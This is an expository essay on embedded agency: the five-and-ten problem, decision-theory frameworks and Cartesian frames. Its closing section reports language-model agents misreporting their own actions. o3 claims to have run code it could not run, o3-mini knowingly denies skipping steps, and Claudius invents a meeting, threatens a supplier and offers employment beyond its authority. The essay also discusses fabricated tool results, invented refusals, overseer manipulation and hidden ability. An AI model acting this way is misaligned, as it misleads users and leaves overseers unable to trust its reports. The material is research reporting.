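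In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein traces the problem to the need to compare actions. An agent could instead take an action once it has proved "if I take this action, I will get at least 7." It then needs a proof only about the action it actually takes, so the "if" part is true. It can't be led into taking the five, because it would then have proved that taking the five brings at least 7, when it brings only 5.

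An agent that compares only one alternative with a fallback option is vulnerable again. It might prove that if it takes the fallback, it gets 1, and so reject the fallback, which makes the "if" part of that statement false. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which has ten as its default, has this design.

So only some agents fall into the trap, and an engineer could probably avoid building one. Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody can say in general what makes one answer to "what if I took the other bill?" better than another, even when the agent knows everything about its world. They don't claim that intelligent machines will take the five dollars.

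### Keeping the agent from knowing

One repair is to stop the agent from proving what it will do. Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent first check whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if so, take that action at once. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this playing chicken with the universe. His agent has an imaginary device that reports whether any given sentence has a proof, so the agent never has to search forever for one.

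To see why the rule works, suppose the agent could prove that if it takes the ten, it gets 0. It can also prove from the world's code that if it takes the ten, it gets 10. Both statements can be true only if it doesn't take the ten, so it could prove that it doesn't. The rule would then make it take the ten, so its proof system would have proved a falsehood. If the system proves only truths, the spurious proof can't exist.

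Benson-Tilsen calls the rule unappealing because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Yet in his model nothing else is certain to work. The agent checks possible outcomes for each action in a fixed order. He proves that it can be sure of acting well only if the first outcome it checks for every action is at least as good as any outcome could be. If the agent could prove that it won't take some action, this order would make that action look as good as possible, much as Nesov's rule does.

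This result doesn't cover every design. A comment on Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) mentions earlier work in which agents with a similar device do without the rule.

A gentler approach is to let the agent remain uncertain about its action until it acts. A machine can't be sure that its hardware will do what its program specifies, so taking the ten always has some small probability, and the agent no longer has to divide by zero. Demski and Garrabrant reply that the resulting answer may still be absurd. Suppose a robot can go left for a reward of 5 or right for a reward of 10. It is confident that it will go left, and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If the damage would also cost it 100 in other ways, it values going right at

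10 − 100 = −90,

so it goes left every time. This may be an accurate estimate of how damaged robots fare on the right-hand path, but it is no guide to how a healthy one would.

Some philosophers go further and hold that people can't assign probabilities to their own options while choosing between them. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, Liu and Price trace this view to Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. Levi called it "deliberation crowds out prediction".

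One of their arguments concerns bets. Suppose that before choosing a bill, someone can buy a ticket that pays $20 if she takes the five. With the ticket, she would take the five and end up with $25 minus the ticket's price. Without it, she would take the ten, so she should pay up to $15 for the ticket. For an ordinary event, that price would mean she thought the event 75% likely, but here it reflects only what she would gain by making the event happen. Rabinowicz's *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* examines this argument critically, and Joyce's *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) rejects Levi's case because it relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) also rejects the thesis and describes several uses for such probabilities.

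The critics seem right about people. A person may hold a belief that a bet fails to measure, and most people would confidently predict that they will take the ten dollars. But even if Spohn and Levi were right, an engineer would still have to deal with the problem, because a program that can read its own code may deduce its next action unless something stops it, whether or not it is rational to do so. If something does stop it, the agent's choice stays outside the world it reasons about while it is choosing, as Alexei's always does.

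### Taking the other bill at random

Another approach is to make the agent try each action now and then. Garrabrant considers this for an agent that uses a logical inductor, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that works like a betting market. Without such trials, suppose that a trader with most of the market's wealth, which is a worst case, bets that the agent will get 0 if it takes the ten. The agent consults the market and takes the five. The bet applied only if the agent took the ten, so it is cancelled, and the trader loses nothing and can repeat it in the next round. The agent never finds out that the trader is wrong, because it never sees what it would get by taking the ten.

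If the agent sometimes picks a bill at random, the trader starts to lose money and the agent learns to take the ten. The agent must not be able to predict when it will pick at random, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds.

An agent that takes the five in 1% of rounds and the ten in the rest averages $9.95 a round, only five cents less than if it always took the ten. The harm would be much greater for a robot driver that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying something disastrous at each decision. After 1,000 decisions, the chance that it had done so at least once would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

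Garrabrant considers a second problem more serious: an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken by choice. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can judge character perfectly but can't foresee a random impulse. An impulsive theft may go well because the interviewer couldn't predict it, but someone disposed to steal would never get the job. If the applicant learns about theft only from random impulses, she may wrongly conclude that choosing to steal would also go well.

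Garrabrant's own example is a variation on the two bills. Suppose the agent also receives $100 whenever a predictor expects it to take the five, and that the predictor can't foresee random choices. While the agent mostly takes the five, it usually gets $105, but it gets $110 when it randomly takes the ten. It concludes that the ten is better and switches. The predictor then expects the ten, so the bonus stops and the agent gets only about $10 per round. Its experiments accurately measured the payoff of an unexpected ten, but they couldn't measure what it would lose by becoming an agent that takes the ten.

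### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

The two bills would be no problem in the decision theory that Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It starts with a set of states, which describe everything outside the agent's control, and a set of consequences. An act is a function *f* that assigns a consequence to each state. The agent gives each state *s* a probability and each consequence a utility *u*, and prefers the act with the highest value of

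Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)).

Savage's theory assigns probabilities to states, not acts. It contains no proposition that the agent will take the five, so the agent can't be certain of it. Taking the ten is the function that gives $10 in every state, and the agent can compare it with taking the five as easily as Alexei compares buttons.

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) argue that this framework lacks what they call richness and austerity. They say it lacks richness because an agent that can think "I will take the ten" should be able to give that thought a probability, and austerity because it forces the agent to consider things she believes to be impossible. Savage's theory requires her to rank every function from states to consequences, including an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. With ten states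 and five consequences, there are 5^10 such functions, or nearly ten million.

They prefer the framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, where acts, states and consequences are all propositions. "It rains" and "I take the ten" both have a probability and a desirability *U*. If *X* and *Y* can't both be true, the desirability of "*X* or *Y*" is a weighted average:

*U*(*X* or *Y*) = (P(*X*) × *U*(*X*) + P(*Y*) × *U*(*Y*)) / (P(*X*) + P(*Y*)).

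For example, suppose the ten might be counterfeit. The agent gives a probability of 0.57 to taking it and finding it genuine, which is worth 10, and 0.03 to taking it and finding it fake, which is worth 0. Taking the ten then has a desirability of

(0.57 × 10 + 0.03 × 0) / 0.6 = 9.5.

The 0.6 is the probability that the agent takes the ten, which Savage's theory does not assign. Jeffrey originally combined his framework with the rule of choosing the most desirable act, which is evidential decision theory, but the framework can also accommodate causal rules.

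If the agent becomes certain that it will take the five, "I take the ten" has a probability of 0. The framework excludes such propositions, so the desirability of taking the ten is undefined. This is better than a spurious value of 0, but it gives the agent no reason to reconsider.

In a discussion below the post, one of its authors defends this exclusion by arguing that someone who says "I should have entered the other room" is often really learning something for next time. In his example, a person repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and sees what was in both before choosing again. This is a plausible account of much everyday regret, but it depends on her seeing what was in the room she didn't choose. Garrabrant's agent never learns anything about the bill it leaves behind.

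A commenter also argued that Savage's theory can be made richer by interpreting "state" and "act" loosely. For instance, a state could include what the agent's body does, and the act could be just an inner decision. The agent could then predict its own movements, but its decision would still be outside the states, so this only moves the boundary between act and state.

Herrmann and his co-authors don't claim that Jeffrey and Bolker solved the problems of embedded agency. Herrmann thinks the framework needs an account of how an agent comes to see something as under her control. His dissertation, *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, proposes that she takes herself to control a matter if the probabilities she gives to its possible outcomes track how desirable she finds them. This allows her to be part of nature and still regard the choice of bill as hers. By itself, though, the condition could also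 hold for a misled agent who thinks the ten is nearly worthless and is nearly certain that she will leave it.

### Cutting the agent out of the world

People take the ten without any of this machinery. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine knowing that she will take the ten, and then wondering what would happen if she took the five. If she considers only the bills, she easily concludes that she would have $5. If she also considers herself, she may reach a strange conclusion, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she still knows that the five is worth less.

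The easy answer comes from briefly taking Alexei's view, in which the agent treats her choice as a free input and ignores whatever in her makes her choose the ten. Anyone who sets a decision problem does the same. They describe the game with the two bills, leaving a hole where the agent goes, and then ask which program would do well in the game. Demski and Garrabrant say that making this hole is most of the work.

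Benson-Tilsen notes that his agent could evaluate the bills correctly by calculating what the world would return if each possible policy were put in the agent's place. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a related fix, in which the reasoning that evaluates the actions cannot access the agent's source code. A commenter observed that this seems to work by bringing back a Cartesian barrier.

The barrier leaves out how the agent decides. This does no harm when the choice is between two bills on a table, because the payout depends only on which bill the agent takes. It leads to mistakes when other things in the world depend on how the agent decides, as they do for the applicant and the interviewer. The agent then has to find every place where its own reasoning affects the result, and it may not recognise all of them. In the comments on Slepnev's 2011 post, Nesov remarked that anyone who could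 find and cut out every instance of an agent in the world would already have solved the problem.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a second Emmy with the same program and experiences as the first. If each has to choose whether to cooperate with the other, they will choose alike. The first Emmy can treat only her own action as the free input. The other robot's choice is then a fixed fact about the world, and the first Emmy does better by defecting. She can also treat both actions as one input, and then she does better by cooperating.

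## Cartesian frames: choosing where the agent ends

Emmy's two answers come from two ways of drawing the line between herself and the world. She can count the other robot as part of the world or as part of herself. A Cartesian frame is a mathematical object that makes such a line explicit. It still separates an agent from an environment, but that separation is only one of many possible descriptions of the same world.

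Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a frame over a set *W* of possible worlds as a triple

*C* = (*A*, *E*, ·).

*A* is the set of the agent's options, and *E* is the set of ways the environment can be. The dot is a function that takes an option *a* and an environment *e* and returns the resulting world, *a* · *e*. If the sets are small, a frame is a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. The table looks like Savage's table of acts and states, but it need not include every conceivable act, and it contains no probabilities or utilities.

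A frame also has no percepts, motor signals or time steps. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that the theory concerns what an agent could do, not what it does or should do. Garrabrant derives counterparts of input, output and time from the pattern of worlds in the table.

### An umbrella and the weather

In Garrabrant's main example, an agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and it either rains or stays sunny.

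| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

A fact corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. The agent can ensure a fact if at least one row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can prevent it if at least one row contains only worlds where it is false. The agent controls a fact if it can do both.

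This agent controls whether it has the umbrella. It has no control over the rain, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one. It has partial control over staying dry, which it can ensure by carrying the umbrella but can't prevent, because even without the umbrella it stays dry if the weather is sunny.

With these definitions, we don't need to specify exactly where an action begins. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* discusses whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. In a frame, she can control both, so we don't have to choose between them.

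### Observation as a conditional choice

The agent in the table can't respond to the weather. Suppose it gains the option of carrying the umbrella only if it rains, and the odd option of carrying it only if the sun shines.

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
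| Carry it only if the sun shines | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The agent now observes the rain, although the table still contains no sensor. In Garrabrant's definition, an agent observes whether a fact is true if, for any options *a* and *b*, it also has an option that gives the same world as *a* whenever the fact is true and the same world as *b* whenever it is false. Because this must hold for every pair of options, the agent also needs the odd option of leaving the umbrella behind when it rains and carrying it when it is sunny.

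The new options also give the agent control over whether the umbrella matches the weather. We could describe whether to match as its basic choice, and "carry it" as the complicated policy of matching when it rains and mismatching when the sun shines. Neither description has priority in Garrabrant's theory.

Under this definition, an agent with only one option observes every fact, because the only pair of options it can form is that option taken twice. A prisoner who can do nothing would count as observing the weather on the other side of the world. So observing a fact in this sense means only that nothing stops the agent's choice from depending on it, which is less than seeing or knowing usually means.

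### Why control excludes observation

Garrabrant proves that, if there is at least one possible environment, an agent can't both control and observe the same fact. In the umbrella example, the agent has one option that ensures it has the umbrella and another that prevents this. If it could also observe whether it has the umbrella, it would need the option "if I have the umbrella, leave it; otherwise, carry it". If the resulting world contained the umbrella, it would have to match a world in which the agent left it, and if not, it would have to match one in which the agent carried it. Both cases are contradictory, so the agent can't have this option.

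More generally, an agent can observe a fact only if the environment alone determines whether it is true, so that the fact holds in every world in a column or in none of them. Suppose the agent learns to turn a sunny day into a rainy one by seeding clouds. The sunny column now contains a rainy world, so the agent can no longer observe whether it rains. It could still observe whether it would have rained anyway, if the worlds in the table recorded that difference and the agent had the right conditional options.

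This is compatible with ordinary experience. Someone who switches on a lamp can see that it is on, but only after she has made the choice. While she is deciding, she can't make her decision depend on its own result. Later, the lamp's state is fixed, and she can decide whether to read based on whether it is on. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests that this gives frames a kind of before and after, since the facts an agent observes must come before those it controls.

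The theorem resembles Levi's claim that deliberation crowds out prediction, but it is weaker. It rules out a choice that depends on its own outcome, whereas Levi ruled out even assigning a probability to one's own choice. An agent can be confident that it will carry the umbrella without observing, in Garrabrant's sense, that it will.

### One world, several frames

The same four worlds fit other frames. A bystander who can affect nothing has one option and faces four environments, so she controls no fact and observes them all. An agent made up of the umbrella's owner and the weather has four options and one environment, so it controls everything and observes nothing. Rain is therefore something the bystander observes but part of the combined agent's action. Swapping the rows and columns of the original frame makes the weather the agent and the umbrella's owner its environment, which is an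 equally valid frame.

In a paper with the same title as Garrabrant's talk, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) give the more natural example of a corporation. Someone can treat the whole company as an agent, or its sales department, or a personal assistant who works there. The assistant may be a subagent of the sales department and of the company, but not of the finance department. They define four operations for moving between such descriptions:

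- Externalizing moves one of the agent's choices into the environment.
- Internalizing moves part of the environment into the agent.
- Committing deletes some of the agent's options.
- Assuming deletes some of the possible environments.

Both of Emmy's calculations start from a frame in which the two robots are a team. The team has four options, one for each combination of choices, and a single environment. Externalizing the other robot's choice makes it part of the environment, which leaves Emmy with two options and two possible environments. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, defecting is better in both environments. Committing the team to identical choices instead leaves two options and one environment, and cooperating is better.

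*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that each learning agent has its own division between its variables and those outside it. What one agent treats as its environment may contain other agents, each with its own division.

### The immediacy assumption as a missing column

Frames can also precisely describe an agent that overlooks its interface. Suppose the agent with the umbrella is a robot that reads the weather from a sensor, and add a third column in which it rains but the sensor is stuck on "dry". The robot's conditional options now depend on what the sensor shows, so "carry the umbrella if the sensor shows rain" leaves the robot without one in the new column. No option has the robot carry the umbrella in both rainy columns but not in the sunny one, so the robot doesn't observe the rain.

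Deleting the third column restores the observation. This operation is called assuming, and here it amounts to the immediacy assumption. Similarly, a person controls whether a heater is on only if the table contains no column in which the switch fails.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* shows that deleting environments can add to what an agent observes and controls but can't take anything away. Forgetting how its sensors and effectors can fail will therefore often make an agent overestimate what it can observe and control, but will never make the agent underestimate it.

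The drawback is that control is all or nothing. A switch that fails once in a million presses gives the agent no more control than one that fails half the time. Garrabrant's example adds an environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, not even whether it has an umbrella, because no option ensures an umbrella in the world with the meteor. It can still ensure that *if* there is no meteor, it has the umbrella. Almost any real agent faces something like the meteor, so a useful frame has to leave out some possibilities. Leaving them out is a visible step that someone can question or undo, which is an advantage over AIXI's fixed channels.

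### Boundaries that hold from a distance

Garrabrant's frames allow many boundaries between agent and environment. Wentworth has proposed an account of what makes some work better than others. On his view, the boundary appears only in a coarse description.

He explains this with a laptop running a short program that multiplies 12 by 5, adds 3 and shows 63 on the screen. A person across the room sees the number but not the voltages in the transistors, because noise in between wipes out nearly all such detail. Let *X* be the detailed state of the laptop, *Y* the detailed state of things far away, and *S* a summary of what each side can still pick up about the other. The boundary holds if

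P(*X*, *Y* | *S*) = P(*X* | *S*) × P(*Y* | *S*),

so that someone who knows the summary learns nothing more about one side by studying the details of the other. The part of *S* that concerns the laptop is its output, and the part that concerns distant things is its input. If anything else gets through, the boundary leaks.

A chess program's fixed channels are accurate by this test, because no opponent's move depends on the chip's temperature. Soares's box with the thermometer fails the test, because the box responds to heat, which isn't part of the program's official output. The boundary can also hold for one observer but fail for another, such as an engineer who opens the case.

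Wentworth's account leaves some freedom about where to draw an agent's boundary. We can put it at the eye or at the optic nerve, because both carry much the same information about distant objects. For actions, he suggests a sharper rule, under which the agent consists of whatever it assumes it controls when it plans. A driver may therefore count the car as part of herself. But if she wrongly assumes that she controls the brakes, the rule puts the boundary in the wrong place.

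Frames have levels of description too, and what an agent observes can depend on the level. Suppose the umbrella's owner has to open the shutters to check the weather, and does so only when her choice depends on it. If the worlds in the table leave out the shutters, this coarser description omits the side effect of looking, and she observes the rain. If the worlds include the shutters, carrying the umbrella after looking leads to a different world from carrying it without looking. No conditional option then exactly matches the unconditional ones, so by Garrabrant's definition she doesn't observe the rain.

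*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) also treats the boundary as something to derive at a given scale. One of its conditions is that the environment may influence what happens inside an agent only through the boundary variables. If those variables are the senses, a person reading a book meets the condition fairly well, but a person who has been drinking does not, because alcohol reaches the brain through the blood.

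### Goals on either side of the line

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) keeps one boundary fixed and asks what an agent could care about on each side of it. Its model contains environmental states, observations, internal states and actions. Four functions connect them:

- *execute* changes the environment according to the action.
- *observe* turns the new state of the environment into an observation.
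- *orient* uses the observation to update the agent's internal state.
- *decide* picks an action from the internal state.

A consequential agent values the states, observations or actions that occur. A paperclip maximiser values states of the environment, while an imaginary "twitch-bot" values only its own twitching. A structural agent values the functions themselves. For example, it might value deciding by a particular rule.

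The distinction matters when an agent seeks a human overseer's approval. A consequential agent picks the action that will earn the most approval, so it has a reason to persuade the overseer that it is conscious and deserves a reward. A structural agent picks the decision rule that the overseer would approve of most, and she would probably reject one that openly involved manipulating her. According to the post, the agent might still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

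Whether a goal concerns the agent or its environment depends partly on where the designer draws the boundary between them. A goal about a camera's picture concerns the agent if the camera counts as part of the agent, and the environment otherwise. Everitt and Hutter's warning about goals that include the sensor therefore applies here too.

The model also gives its structural agents control over *decide* alone. How they observe and how their actions take effect stay fixed, which is the exemption assumption again. But as the post points out, the rule an agent follows can still affect which inputs it gets. For example, people ask a question-answering system harder questions if they think it can answer them. A system whose goal is a high score may then have a reason to hide its ability.

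### Is agency relative to a frame?

If the line between agent and environment can move, whether something is an agent may have no single answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that it must be measured relative to a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical and holds that each essential property of agency, as drawn from earlier accounts, depends on a frame.

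For example, a thermostat and its heater together keep a room near 20 degrees, which looks like steering toward a goal, but the metal strip inside the thermostat just bends when it warms up. Whether the thermostat steers anything depends on how much of the heating system we count as part of it, and on whether we count 20 degrees as a goal.

This does not make agency a matter of taste. A passenger is at rest relative to her train and moving relative to the track, and a simple rule converts one speed into the other. Externalizing and internalizing do something similar for frames over the same worlds, but they only move choices across the boundary between agent and environment. No comparable rule converts one opinion about a thermostat's goal into another, so the comparison with physics only partly supports Abel and colleagues.

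### Which boundary should an agent believe in?

An agent that understands Cartesian frames may still not know where it ends. Emmy can write down both of her frames correctly, but the mathematics doesn't determine which she should use. The Alignment Newsletter, in which Rohin Shah summarised Garrabrant's series, warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild list probabilities over environments as future work, so a frame can't yet express how likely a column is.

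Part of the answer is that a frame can be wrong about which worlds are possible. Each cell in the table stands for a world that the agent and environment could produce together. Emmy's frame with two columns includes worlds in which she and the other robot choose differently. If both run the same program on the same inputs, and nothing malfunctions, those worlds can't occur, so the frame is wrong about her situation. The frame in which both choose alike doesn't include those worlds.

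A causal decision theorist would reject this test. She would say that the unequal cells show what would happen if Emmy alone chose differently, and that they can be useful even if that never happens. Frames therefore don't settle the dispute about counterfactuals from the five-and-ten problem, but they make it easier to see that the two sides disagree about which cells belong in the table.

The complaint is stronger for events that damage the boundary. A frame assumes an agent with a set of options, and an accident can take those options away. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) calls an agent "sensitive" to any state of the environment that changes how its sensors, policy or actuators work. For example, the agent may need some resource to keep its eyesight sharp, or it may lose a limb.

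Frames can represent more of this than their name suggests, because their cells contain worlds, not percepts. The meteor's column contains a world in which the agent never exists. Suppose a robot can walk or stay, and can then raise or lower its arm, which gives it four options. In a column where it loses the arm before it can move it, raising and lowering lead to the same world, leaving two outcomes. If that column is the only one, Garrabrant and his co-authors merge the duplicate rows, and the robot has two options. An anvil that crushes a machine's processor can be represented the same way, because whatever the machine planned to do afterwards makes no difference to which world results.

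The environment can thus change what an option achieves, or make it achieve nothing, but it can't influence which option the agent picks, because a frame treats that choice as free. Like AIXI, frames leave out this influence, which is the factor P(*a* | *s*) in Everitt and colleagues' physicalistic model. Flint criticised a similar omission in the agent model. A modeller can include a mushroom's effect on someone's thinking by externalizing everything that person decides after eating it. Those later decisions then belong to the environment, where anything may influence them, but the decision whether to eat the mushroom is still treated as free.

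Other models remove this last exemption. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the agent as a process running inside its environment. The agent's inputs, outputs and internal state are all parts of that environment, and the size of its internal state limits what it can do. In later work, which he discusses on AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant looks for a way to model how choices and guesses depend on one another without taking belief or agency as basic. But an agent needs a list of options to make a decision, and a model that fully determines what the agent does no longer provides one.

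The best reply is therefore that an agent shouldn't treat any one boundary as the true one. It can choose within one frame and use another to check what the first leaves out. Someone who hands over her car keys before a party does this. At six o'clock, she treats her midnight decision about whether to drive as part of the environment and plans around it, even though at midnight it will seem to be her own free choice.

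## Language-model agents that misjudge what they can see and do

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers add software that carries out some of what it writes, such as a request to run a program or send an email, and puts the results into its input. The boundary between this agent and its environment changes whenever an engineer adds or removes a tool. The same model may have access to a computer in one conversation and not in the next, and it has to work out which from its training and its input. Some models have got this badly wrong, claiming to do things they had no means of doing or treating real computers as part of an exercise.

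### A predictor joined to tools

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* explains this design by comparing it with a brain. Brains evolved to control bodies, and they predict because prediction helps with control. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep an animal upright and breathing, and circuits that evolved later adjust what those do. A language-model agent is built in the opposite order. The model first learns to predict text, and engineers then use its predictions for control.

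The software runs the model in a loop. It writes a prompt containing the task, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with reasoning and a request for a tool. The software reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, repeating the process until a stopping rule applies. The software also controls what the agent remembers, how often it may retry and what it may access or change. As long as the software controls these things, training the model on the results of its own actions doesn't remove the cut between model and software.

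The design has advantages. Most text comes from people who had already worked out how to do something, so the model starts with knowledge that would be hard to gain by trial and error. Engineers can replace a tool without retraining the model. Because every request passes through as text, they can also log, limit or block it.

A brain has continuous access to signals about hunger, arousal and errors in its movements, but a language model can take account of a failed tool or a changed permission only if the software puts it into words, so a designer has to anticipate it. Small changes in the wording can also greatly change the agent's behaviour. A model that has learned mainly from records of people's actions may discuss a plan fluently but be poor at judging whether it would work with the tools available.

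None of this makes false claims unavoidable, since a model with no information about a computer could answer that it doesn't know whether it has one.

### The laptop that o3 did not have

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. They tested an early version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code. When a user asked for a large prime number, o3 gave one and said it had tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 said it had made a copying error. In another conversation it said that it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the result into its answer.

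The researchers collected more than a thousand conversations, some conducted by people and some by another AI system. They found similar claims in o1 and o3-mini, two earlier reasoning models, and fewer in OpenAI's GPT models. Because they were looking for false claims, their results don't show how often an ordinary user would have encountered one.

They suggested several explanations, the simplest being that the model was continuing a familiar kind of text. People who post a program's output have usually run it on a computer, and many of them own a laptop.

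Training may also have rewarded the claims. Suppose a grader gives 1 to an answer that seems to have been tested, 0.5 to an honest guess, and 0 to a false claim of testing that it catches. A model that hasn't tested its answer then earns more on average by claiming it has, if the grader catches fewer than half of these claims. This would be reward hacking, like the cases that followed the delusion box.

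Or the model may have learned to report running code in settings where it had the tools to do so. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes models that can browse the web and run Python while they reason. Such a model would often be right to say "I ran this in Python", and it might keep saying so in conversations without the tool. This fits the claims about running code fairly well, but not the MacBook, which was never one of o3's tools. That detail probably came from human text.

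The last explanation is that o3 could not see its earlier reasoning, because the software discarded it after each answer. When a user asked how it had found a number, o3 could only guess, and a truthful answer would have been that it had no record.

At least one of OpenAI's models seems to have made such a claim knowingly. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to factor 6,340,427, which is 1861 × 3407, without skipping steps. It failed to find the factors. According to the summary of its reasoning, it relied on rough checks, recognised that it had skipped steps against its instructions, and decided to tell the user that it hadn't. They chose this example because it was blatant, but they report that the model frequently gave the same assurance. If the summary matches the model's actual reasoning, which it may not, o3-mini was not confused about what it had done.

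### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a stranger case from the spring of 2025. For about a month, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices, write to customers and ask Andon Labs' staff to restock the shop.

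On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another company to do the restocking. That night it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

The next morning Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. After it noticed the date was 1 April, its notes recorded a meeting with security at which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting or joke had taken place, but Claudius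 gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop.

The bottleneck can't be the whole explanation, because Claudius's instructions stated that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs would do the physical work. But they also described it as the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a "home office". In most text, the owner of a small business with a home office is a human being. The one sentence identifying Claudius as a digital agent may have had little effect after weeks of messages about stock and suppliers.

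That is only a guess, and Anthropic says it doesn't know what set the episode off or how Claudius recovered. It notes that the set-up was partly deceptive. For example, Claudius thought it was using email, but its messages went through Slack, an office chat program. The episode happened only once, so it can't show how often such errors occur. Claudius also made a smaller error about its own channels. It received payments through Venmo, a payment app, but for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

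Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with newer models and better tools. One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, where previously it had guessed. The failures in this phase were different, though some still concerned what Claudius could do. After a report of shoplifting, it offered a member of staff $10 an hour to be its security officer, although it had no authority to employ anyone.

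### Reports of actions that never happened

By 2026 researchers had begun to measure false reports by agents with tools. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models and looked at the runs that ended in a wrong answer. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model fabricated tool use in none of these runs, while Hermes 3, a version of Llama, did so in 42.5% of its own, the highest share of any model tested.

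Most of these fabrications occurred because the run ended before the tool could start. In 469 wrong runs, a model from a commercial developer received no result because no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model had written its tool request and its final answer together, and the software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run. The answer therefore stated the result that the model expected. On the comparator account, patients who insist that they have just raised a paralysed arm make a similar mistake.

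The software is partly responsible, since it could have stopped the model after the request and made it wait. Another Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a different interface, which illustrates the sensitivity that *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes. The 42.5% therefore reflects the combination of a model and its software. The figures exclude any run in which a model skipped the tool and guessed correctly.

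Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested the model's honesty separately from its choice of tool. In each of their 1,024 test items, the software forced a tool call and returned an unusable result, such as an empty, outdated or garbled value. With instructions like those of a commercial product, 14.1% of the responses were dishonest. Some gave a value that the tool's result did not support. Others refused to answer and invented a policy or a limit on the model's abilities, which understated what the agent could do.

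The rate of dishonest responses depended on how the tool labelled its result. It was zero when the label was "error" and reached 45.3% when the label was "ok" but the value was unusable. Sethi and colleagues compared several instructions meant to prevent the problem and concluded that the decisive factor was whether the instructions named failure as a possible state. Trust in the tool was not decisive, although the case resembles that of the agent that trusted a stuck thermometer. The models seem to have been able to report a failure once they were told that one could happen. None of the nine agent frameworks the researchers examined included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

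*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of false report. In a false success, the agent claims to have done something it could not do, such as checking a web page after the browser timed out. In a fabricated detail, it describes something it never received, such as the contents of a missing attachment. In the paper's tests, agents fabricated fewer details without becoming less helpful. The rate of fabricated detail fell from 28.3% to 14.3% and 0.8%, while the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 89.2% and 98.8%.

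These studies don't yield a single rate, because one counts fabrications among wrong answers and another counts dishonest responses after a guaranteed failure. Neither measures how often tools fail in ordinary work. If a tool failed silently once in 100 calls and 14.1% of the responses to those failures were dishonest, an agent that made 200 calls a day would give a false report about once every three or four days, which is rare enough for a user to stop checking.

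### What another agent can see

Agents that work together also have to judge what the others can observe. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* tests this with an agent A that watches agent B through a camera and microphones. The model has to predict where B thinks A is. If A is behind B, for instance, B may have to rely on the sound of A's footsteps alone.

The paper's proposed method works in two stages. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts facts from A's recording, such as which way B is facing. In the second, DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses these facts to reason about what B would believe. It counts A as visible to B if

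|α| ≤ Φ / 2,

where α is the angle between the direction B is facing and the direction of A, and Φ is the width of B's field of view. With a field of 120 degrees, B can see A up to 60 degrees to either side. Beyond that, the model has to rely on what B could hear and on how A has moved.

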